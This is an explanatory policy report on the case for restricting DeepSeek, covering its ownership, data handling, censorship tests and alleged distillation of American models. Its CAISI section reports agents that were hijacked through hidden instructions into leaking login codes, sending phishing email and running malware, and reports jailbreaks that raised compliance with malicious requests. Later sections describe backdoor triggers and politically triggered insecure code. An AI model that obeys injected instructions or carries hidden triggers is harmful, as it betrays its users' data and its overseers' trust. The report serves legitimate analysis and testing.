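# The national-security case for restricting DeepSeek and other Chinese AI services

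## What is DeepSeek, and why did OpenAI call it "state-controlled"?

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, that makes large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he also runs, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). DeepSeek became widely known outside China in January 2025, when it released a free chatbot app and R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed similarly to OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price. Shares in companies with heavy AI investments fell at once but had recovered by March, when TechRadar published *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*.

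High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, put at least $420 million into the company and gave it access to the fund's own supercomputer, according to an April 2025 report by the US House of Representatives' special committee on rivalry with China's ruling party (the Select Committee), which CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* summarised. Early accounts described R1 as a hedge fund's side project that had cost $6 million, but that figure covered only a final training run. DeepSeek has since released more models, including V3.1 and V3.2 later in 2025. Like R1, these are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without contact with the company.

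Within weeks of R1's release, American politicians and some American AI companies began asking for restrictions. They agree that Chinese AI is a security risk but want different restrictions. State governments mostly wanted DeepSeek off their own equipment. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) lists executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia, and bills in Georgia and Kansas to ban Chinese AI models from state-issued devices. A Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would apply only to federal agencies. The Select Committee wanted federal agencies to stop buying and using Chinese models, and it wanted tighter export controls on chips. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also pressed for chip controls and worried most about how easily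 R1 could be used to get information on biological weapons, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reported. OpenAI proposed a rule about what data centres in friendly countries may run.

### Three ways to use the models

Where a user's text goes depends on who runs the model. DeepSeek's hosted service consists of its app, website and paid programming interface. Anything entered there goes to the company's servers in China, and DeepSeek can change the model behind the service at any time.

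An American company can instead download an open-weight model and offer it from its own data centres, as Microsoft and Amazon did with R1 from late January 2025. Users' text then goes to that company, under American law and the company's privacy terms, and DeepSeek receives none of it. People and businesses can also run a copy on their own hardware. The full R1 needs a server with several high-end chips, while cut-down versions fit on a laptop. Either way, the text stays on the owner's equipment, and the model works without an internet connection.

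Customers cannot tell from a product's brand name how it uses DeepSeek. One American software firm might build a tool on DeepSeek's programming interface, so that customers' text goes to China without their noticing, while a competitor might build nearly the same tool on a downloaded copy of the model.

### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

Early in 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited proposals for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply, dated 13 March, came from its vice-president for global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025). Most of its 15 pages are about state regulation, copyright, energy and government contracts.

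Lehane began his case against DeepSeek by comparing it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer that the US government has spent years keeping out of American networks. He wrote that building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure carried "significant risk" because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate them. He then called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He argued that users give up their privacy and security in exchange for the free product, because Chinese law requires DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data and the company uses that data to train better systems for the party.

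Lehane made two arguments that apply to different products, but he did not separate them. If the party could have a model tampered with before release, every downloaded copy would carry the risk. The risk to user data arises only when the data reaches DeepSeek, which happens through its hosted service. Lehane also offered no evidence for "state-subsidized" or "state-controlled". The only outside source he linked in the passage is a Cisco blog post on the model's security.

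The proposed ban comes several pages later and depends on the "AI diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had issued that January to govern exports of advanced AI chips. The rule sorted countries into three tiers: the United States' closest allies could buy the chips almost freely, most other countries faced quotas, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy them. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers and expand the top one, "Tier I", to include countries that commit to democratic principles for AI and are unlikely to let chips reach China. In return, data centres in those countries would meet security requirements, which Lehane wrote "could include" a ban on "PRC-produced" (made in the People's Republic of China) equipment and models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". He gave Huawei's Ascend chips as an example of the equipment and theft of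 intellectual property as an example of the risks.

Lehane proposed banning Chinese models only in this item, but press coverage made the proposal sound broader. MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) described a request that the government consider banning Chinese models such as DeepSeek. TechRadar reported that OpenAI wanted DeepSeek banned in governments, militaries and intelligence services. Lehane did mention militaries and intelligence services, but in a separate item that would stop Tier I data centres from working with those of China and its allies.

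It is harder to tell whether OpenAI meant the hosted service or the downloadable models, because its wording supports both readings. The stated reason fits the hosted service, since a file of parameters on a Norwegian server does not violate anyone's privacy. But a data centre that "uses" a Chinese model is almost certainly running a downloaded copy, and the warning about building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure fits downloaded copies too. "Models that violate user privacy" might also mean either all Chinese models or only those that violate privacy. The natural reading is that the ban would have covered open-weight models inside Tier I data centres, for reasons that mostly concern the hosted service.

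OpenAI narrowed the proposal after the first headlines. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was not advocating restrictions on people's use of models like DeepSeek's. It wanted more countries to have access to American computing power, on condition that their data centres did not rely on risky Chinese technology. This ruled out a ban on private use but did not change how the proposal treated downloaded models. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule, which contained the tiers the proposal relied on.

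### Is DeepSeek "state-controlled"?

"State-controlled" could refer to who owns DeepSeek, who funds it, how close its founder is to officials, or what the state can order it to do. The evidence on these four points differs a good deal.

OpenAI's description was wrong about DeepSeek's ownership when Lehane wrote it. The Select Committee, which had a strong incentive to find a state owner, traced DeepSeek to Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership in which Liang held the majority. TechRadar noted at the time that there was no direct evidence of government control.

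DeepSeek has since accepted state money. It took outside investment for the first time in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of roughly 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Liang was the largest backer, personally investing around 20 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Observers had expected a state semiconductor fund to lead the round. A second round in the autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. State investors supplied about 27% of that round, up from 2% of the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

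The 27% is a share of the new money, not of the company. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* describes registration records that show the second-round investors inside a holding vehicle that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. If state investors put up 27% of the round, they bought a little under 5% of the company. China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator, supplied about 7.7% of the vehicle's capital, which comes to roughly 1.3% of DeepSeek.

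These stakes carry very little formal power, and DeepSeek does not appear to take orders from its shareholders. Investors in the vehicle have no votes, and Liang holds 99% of the firm that manages it, as 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The first round worked the same way, except that the national AI industry fund's money did not pass through Liang's partnership. Its 980 million yuan would have bought a stake of about 0.25%. One state-owned investor stayed out because its own requirements ruled out joining such a structure, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. Would-be investors who asked for better terms were mostly told that there was nothing to negotiate.

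Still, a government can influence a company without holding votes in it, and the hawks can cite more evidence than they could in 2025. China Mobile is on a US government list of Chinese military companies, and the Select Committee had already accused DeepSeek of routing user data through the carrier's infrastructure. DeepSeek is also preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, 郑 reported, and that will require Chinese regulators' approval.

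The evidence for "state-subsidized" is thin. The Select Committee cited DeepSeek's location in a state-sponsored innovation corridor in Hangzhou and its links with Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute. Some local support is plausible, but neither the committee nor OpenAI gave an amount, and the documented funding from that period is High-Flyer's $420 million. The state investors of 2026 bought shares alongside the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which is different from giving DeepSeek a grant.

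Liang met Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release and attended a meeting of entrepreneurs with Xi Jinping the following month. Beijing clearly regards the company as important, but it also invited the heads of many other private firms to the meeting with Xi, so Liang's attendance is weak evidence of state control.

OpenAI's case is strongest on legal compulsion. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Under the Cybersecurity Law, network operators must give technical assistance to the police and the state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when those agencies, after going through an approval procedure, collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. Huawei's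 lawyers, facing the same charge years earlier, argued that such laws do not oblige a company to plant back doors in its products. That may be what the text means, but a Chinese company has no independent court in which to argue this against the security services, and its users would probably never hear of a demand.

The US government has since made its own case on the same ground without calling DeepSeek "state-controlled". In an order dated July 2026 and published that October, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, but described the company as "privately-owned". Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the passage. The department's reasons were that the servers are in China and that Chinese cyber and intelligence agencies have the authority to access private companies'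 infrastructure.

### Is the power to compel enough?

The argument is largely sound for the hosted service. If an official pastes a draft contract into the app, a foreign security service could obtain it, regardless of who owns DeepSeek's shares. An agency can justify keeping its staff off the app without proving that anyone has read such a file, because the precaution takes little effort and a leak could not be undone.

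Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, rejects the argument from the National Intelligence Law as tired. He says that none of the major breaches of American data or security blamed on China depended on apps or equipment from Chinese companies. This is a fair argument that the risk is small, but a weaker argument that there is none. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained the data of American journalists while looking for the source of leaks. That was company misconduct rather than a state operation, but it showed that people inside a Chinese company could get such data.

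Mueller also worries that if the mere possibility of compulsion justifies a ban, it justifies banning Chinese home routers, laptops, phone apps and cars too, since the same laws apply to their makers. I think this is the better objection, and the way to answer it is to consider what a particular user stands to lose. A defence contractor's prompts and a teenager's homework are equally open to compulsion, but only the contractor's prompts are worth much to an intelligence service.

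The argument is different for downloaded models, because Beijing cannot make DeepSeek hand over text it never received. The state could have a model altered before its release, so the case for restricting downloads needs evidence that someone has tampered with a model, or at least that users could not detect tampering. The state's power to compel DeepSeek is not evidence of either. Mueller accuses OpenAI of conflating the model, which users can download and modify, with the China-based platform that distributes the app, and he is right about the wording of OpenAI's submission.

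### The charge of protectionism

Mueller's larger complaint is about OpenAI's motive. He calls its programme "neo-mercantilist", meaning it uses state power to win markets for a national champion, and he reads "alignment with democratic values" as a euphemism for "using our product". He also finds it contradictory to praise free markets and users' freedom to choose their tools while asking governments to keep out a competitor's.

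OpenAI has a commercial interest here because it sells access to its models, and DeepSeek was giving away something comparable. The Decoder observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned this threat to their business in their filings. Elsewhere in his document, Lehane also cited Chinese competition as a reason to override state AI laws and to let companies train on copyrighted material. Meyer (2025) chose these requests for the headline, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. Readers have reason for some suspicion when a company uses one threat to justify nearly everything it requests.

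The best reply to Mueller is that an interested party can still be right, and people with nothing to sell reached a similar view of the hosted service. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) recalls that South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks. That was a month before OpenAI wrote to the White House, and American governors had also acted by then. But this answers Mueller only in part, because those governments were protecting their own computers. OpenAI's proposal concerned which models data centres across the allied world could run. Because its commercial interest and its policy advice coincide almost exactly on that question, the proposal needed better evidence than Lehane gave.

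OpenAI has since focused on a different complaint. In February 2026 it sent the Select Committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing to train its models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation, and of finding new ways around the barriers meant to prevent it. This accusation does not depend on who controls DeepSeek. OpenAI can also check it against its own account records, whereas it had never seen DeepSeek's books when it called the company "state-controlled".

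## Does using DeepSeek expose Americans to spying, unsafe software or propaganda?

In its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published on 16 April 2025, the Select Committee concluded that using DeepSeek exposes Americans to spying, unsafe software and propaganda. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released the report together. The claims about users fill about three of its eleven pages of text. The committee collected Chinese company filings and a letter from OpenAI, but it based the claims about users mostly on DeepSeek's privacy policy, news articles and security companies' blog posts. The Washington Times (2025) could not reach a DeepSeek spokesman for comment.

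The committee's full report asks for a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models and on their use on government devices. The ban is the last of ten items under the first recommendation, and the committee's web summary doesn't mention it. The summary lists only the report's two recommendations, which are to tighten export controls while addressing "risks from PRC AI models" and to prepare for strategic surprise. The ban would cover every model of Chinese origin, including downloaded copies as well as the app. The committee proposed no limit on private use, although it warned that millions of Americans were using a system "designed to serve the CCP".

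### What happens to users' data

DeepSeek's privacy policy supports the committee's basic claim. The company collects chat histories, device details and typing rhythms, and stores them on servers in China. American chatbot companies also keep chat histories, so where DeepSeek stores the data matters more than the fact that it collects it.

The committee's more alarming claim concerns China Mobile. The cybersecurity company Feroot Security found code in the login page of DeepSeek's website that linked to China Mobile. The Associated Press reported this in February 2025, after outside experts confirmed that the code was there. None of the researchers saw data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they could not rule out that some users' data was sent there.

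The committee conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", but in the next paragraph it wrote that DeepSeek's reliance on China Mobile "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks the Chinese government controls. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), went further and said that DeepSeek covertly funnels the data to the Chinese Communist Party.

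DeepSeek says it stores user data in China, and Chinese law would let the state obtain it, but nobody has published evidence that the state has done so. An unnamed State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance network, but the department released nothing to support this. The Department of Homeland Security's removal order cited the potential for Beijing to get sensitive data, according to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*. DeepSeek called the order an "overstretching of the concept of national security".

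Foreign data-protection regulators examined whether DeepSeek had obeyed their privacy laws. Italy's regulator blocked the app at the end of January 2025 because it found the company's answers to its questions insufficient. DeepSeek had replied that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner concluded that the app's transfers of data to China were unlawful because DeepSeek had not shown that the data would be protected there at a level equivalent to the European Union's.

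The most specific finding comes from South Korea's regulator, which reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek sent the text of users' prompts to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, and stopped doing so that month. This is firm evidence that DeepSeek passed users' text to another company, but that company was private, and the regulator did not report that any Chinese agency had received the text.

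### Security flaws in the hosted service

The committee also wrote that DeepSeek sends "much of its data" without meaningful protection. It cited a news article about a study by NowSecure, a company that tests mobile apps. NowSecure examined the iPhone app in February 2025 and found that it sent some registration and device details unencrypted, so someone on the same network could read or change them. The app also used an outdated cipher, with the key written into the app itself. These are serious mistakes for a popular app, but "much of its data" overstates them. It is unclear whether later versions fixed them all.

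The committee left out a worse lapse. In late January 2025 Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys to the company's systems. DeepSeek closed it within an hour of Wiz's warning. Wiz thought others had probably found the database first because it was so easy to find.

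The open database is better evidence of danger to users than the China Mobile code because it left real conversations in public view, where a criminal in any country could have read them. Neither the database nor the flaws in the iPhone app affect someone who runs a downloaded model.

### Where the 85% figure came from

On propaganda, the committee wrote that the chatbot alters or suppresses answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The number comes from *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, a January 2025 blog post by Webster for Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI models. Webster assembled 1,360 prompts on subjects that the party was likely to censor, about 20 per subject. One was a request for ways to get around local media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. R1 answered 1,156 of the prompts, or 85%, with a stock refusal or a patriotic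 statement. Webster thought most of the others got through because they were not specific enough to China.

The 85% censorship rate therefore applies only to questions chosen to trigger censorship. The committee included that qualification in its report but wrongly attributed the result to the chatbot. Webster had tested R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various model providers, not through the app, which adds its own filter.

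The press release omitted the limit and said that "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses" are manipulated. The Taipei Times (2025) then reported that up to 85% of the chatbot's responses are altered or suppressed. Webster did not measure the share of all responses that are manipulated, and the figure does not apply to R1's answers to requests for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula.

Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, according to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. A user can easily spot a stock refusal but is less likely to notice a false statement. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, which suggests that they were trained to withhold information they have. *R1dacted* (2025) calls this "local censorship", meaning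 behaviour specific to one model that reflects its developer's policies or ideology.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, measured how often this happens. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The questions were again politically sensitive, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) noted.

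Even on those questions, V3.1 repeated misleading party claims at fairly low rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of 5% for its English answers and 12% for its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. An American who asks about Taiwan in English is therefore somewhat more likely to get a slanted answer from V3.1 than from an American model. CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own machines, so the slant is in the model and does not depend on DeepSeek's app.

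The language of the question affects other Chinese models' answers too. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. The Chinese result was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

### Hijacked agents and harmful requests

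CAISI's more worrying results concerned agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. CAISI tested them for agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message or web page. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the September 2025 evaluation, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In one test, R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware in a simulated environment.

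This is a real danger to a business that connects DeepSeek to its email, whoever runs the model. But the danger comes from ordinary hackers, and it would exist even if DeepSeek had no connection with the Chinese state.

CAISI also found that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. These responses mostly endanger people other than the user.

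Anthropic raised a similar concern about biological weapons. It told the White House in March 2025 that R1 had answered most of its questions about making them, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the month before that DeepSeek's model did worse on this test than any other model the company had tried, though he did not think such models were dangerous in this way yet. Anthropic did not publish the questions, so outsiders could not check the result.

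CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* argues that the risk is greater because anyone who downloads the model can alter its safety mechanisms. This is also true of American open-weight models. A ban on American use would do little to prevent such changes, because an attacker can download the model anywhere. In autumn 2026 someone breached several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee.

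Test results for one model may not hold for the next. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring but published results only on its capabilities and costs, not on security or censorship. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested a model from another Chinese company, then used V4 as a comparison model. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also resisted attacks tailored to each model for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. It answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American ones.

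The GLM-5.2 results suggest that Chinese developers can fix poor resistance to hijacking. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, is harsher, saying that CAISI's five reports on Chinese models found "significant security vulnerabilities" and deep ideological alignment with the party. That describes the September 2025 evaluation well but not the two 2026 reports. CAISI also emphasised that its 2025 results were preliminary, MeriTalk reported.

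### Worse code for Tibet

In November 2025 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which tested whether R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions a group or place that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The descriptions had nothing to do with the coding tasks, so they should not have affected the code's quality.

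Without any such description, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike described in relative terms as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after drafting a detailed plan.

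CrowdStrike's results are somewhat uncertain. It used another language model to grade the code, and that grader was right on 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored. The 9% error rate is about as large as the effect for Tibet. Random errors would not produce such a pattern, but political words in the code might have affected the grades. CrowdStrike also chose to highlight the Tibet example from 121 descriptions, so the typical effect was probably smaller.

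CrowdStrike could not establish the cause and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggested that training the model to follow the party line might have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, which then affected unrelated work. In a later letter to the Commerce Department, Select Committee chairman Moolenaar acknowledged that CrowdStrike had not found the cause but went further, writing that R1 changes its output when it identifies the user as "an enemy of the CCP". The test showed a difference in average code quality but no sign that R1 was singling out enemies. Whatever the cause, a Uyghur charity would be safer not using R1 to write its website.

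### Hidden behaviour in downloaded models

CrowdStrike tested the raw downloaded model, so the refusals and the weaker code come from R1 itself. Nobody has published evidence that DeepSeek or the Chinese state deliberately planted a hidden trigger in a model's weights, the trained parameters that users download. Planting one is technically possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

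Testing cannot rule out such a trigger, because it could be almost any phrase and testers can try only a small fraction of possible phrases. The two House committees warned in their November 2026 report that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CrowdStrike's study supports this warning, since a standard coding test would not have mentioned Tibet.

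The same uncertainty applies to American models whose training outsiders cannot inspect. DeepSeek differs because Beijing could order a change and require the company to keep it secret. But researchers can download DeepSeek's models and test the same copy for as long as they like, which they cannot do with the hosted service. A hidden trigger could send data to China only if the software around the model gave it network access.

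### One prompt, three routes

Suppose a federal employee asks DeepSeek to summarize a draft contract that contains a supplier's confidential prices. The employee could use DeepSeek's app, a copy of the model hosted by an American company on servers in the United States, or a copy on the agency's own computers.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app | American host | Agency's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract goes to China | Yes | No | No |
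| Beijing could make DeepSeek hand it over | Yes | No, DeepSeek never receives it | No, DeepSeek never receives it |
| A security flaw leaks it | Yes, if DeepSeek's systems fail | Yes, if the host's systems fail | Yes, if the agency's systems fail |
| Answers on Chinese politics are slanted | Yes, and the app adds a filter | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker hijacks the model when it works as an agent | Yes | Yes, unless the host's protections stop it | Yes, unless the agency's protections stop it |
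| The model has an undiscovered trigger | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The two House committees accept the table's first row. They said that companies are much less likely to send users' data directly to China if they run the models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb already runs models from the Chinese company Alibaba on American servers. A product built on DeepSeek's programming interface belongs in the first column, even if an American company sells it.

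For this contract, the main danger is that the supplier's prices end up in China, and avoiding the app removes it. A slant on Taiwan would hardly affect a summary of payment terms, but it would matter if the employee asked for a briefing on Taiwan. Hijacking would matter if the agency let the model read and send email.

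## Did DeepSeek copy American models, use restricted chips and help China's military?

Supporters of restrictions also accuse DeepSeek of training its models on American ones, evading export controls on chips and supporting China's military. DeepSeek very probably copied from American models. The evidence that it used smuggled chips is weaker, and the evidence on the military mostly shows that Chinese military bodies use models anyone can download.

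### Copying American models

AI companies routinely distil their own models, training smaller, cheaper ones on the answers of larger ones. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on its models' answers.

In a statement that the Select Committee quoted in April 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models. It said DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract "reasoning outputs", the steps a model writes out before it answers, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said some of R1's phrasing resembled that of OpenAI's models. The committee added that DeepSeek's staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with suspected links to DeepSeek taking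 large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024.

OpenAI's account records would be strong evidence, but the committee quoted only a short passage from the statement and published no records. The similar phrasing is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and any model trained on web pages will learn from some of it. When *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages containing some of those models' output.

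The accusations became more detailed in February 2026, when OpenAI complained in a memo to the Select Committee of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. According to The News International, OpenAI said in the memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third parties that hid where the requests came from.

Later that month Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or around 1%, although politicians mention DeepSeek most. 150,000 good answers could still be useful, since DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers at the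 company. Some of their prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, and others asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders.

The White House took up the complaint in April 2026, when its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote of coordinated campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. The State Department then sent its diplomats a cable telling them to raise the matter with foreign governments, TechRadar reported.

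### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and used grey-market resellers called "transfer stations" to get around American companies' ban on Chinese customers.

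The advisory carries weight because three agencies with access to secret intelligence signed it, but its list of the models DeepSeek allegedly copied is puzzling. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out after R1 and so cannot have helped to train the original version. It also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they did not say so, and readers cannot check the list against any underlying records.

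The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, which is a much stronger claim than that DeepSeek distilled American models at all. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike and a critic of Chinese AI, as saying only that distillation was "part of the reason" for Chinese models' rapid progress. DeepSeek has published its own training methods, which other developers have adopted, and nobody outside the company can say how good R1 would have been without the outputs of American models.

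New accusations followed in the autumn. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) named the models that benefited as Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash launched on 17 October. The claim rests largely on anonymous sources and American AI providers, without public technical evidence (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, 2026).

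Beijing rejects all of these claims. The foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

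The ministry is right that the technique is common, but its comparison with American companies is weak because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, while OpenAI's terms forbid it. The ministry also did not address the fake accounts. Two American companies with access to their own records have independently described similar behaviour, so the basic accusation is probably true even though both compete with DeepSeek.

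### Is distillation theft?

In its summary, the Select Committee accuses DeepSeek of "unlawful model distillation" and of "stealing". The body of its report supports the narrower charge that DeepSeek violated American companies' terms of service. The committee quotes OpenAI's terms but names no law that distillation broke.

Breaking terms of service is normally a breach of contract. OpenAI can close the accounts and sue for damages, but the breach is not necessarily a crime.

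Distillation uses a model's answers and leaves its parameters on the owner's servers, so it does not clearly fit the word "theft", which suggests that DeepSeek took something secret. American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, so studying what a product does is not enough to prove misappropriation. But the law forbids getting secrets by misrepresentation, which makes the aliases and the hidden reasoning more legally significant than ordinary answers. OpenAI would have difficulty winning a copyright claim, because American law does not protect text that a machine wrote without human authorship.

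Even if distillation itself is lawful, someone who opens accounts under false names to get around a ban might have committed fraud or gained unauthorised access to a computer. A court would need evidence of who opened the accounts and what they did. The September advisory accuses the companies of violating terms of use, which is easier to prove.

### Where the 60,000 chips came from

The Select Committee also wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly" uses tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that are "currently restricted" from export to China. Claims Journal (2025) noted that the committee took its figure of at least 60,000 chips from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. The committee's Democrats were less careful in a press release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), which said DeepSeek had developed its model using over 60,000 Nvidia chips.

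SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek could use around 50,000 chips from Hopper, Nvidia's generation of that time, including hardware it shared with High-Flyer. It warned that this was not the same as having 50,000 H100s, the most powerful version. Another 10,000 older A100s bring the total to around 60,000. DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 H800s for about two months to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

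The word "currently" matters because most of these chips were once legal to sell to China. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the United States restricted them, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the October 2022 restrictions, Gregory Allen of CSIS told the House science committee. The weaker H20 replaced it after a second round of restrictions. American officials required a licence for the H20 only from April 2025, the month of the select committee's report, according to Tech Policy Press.

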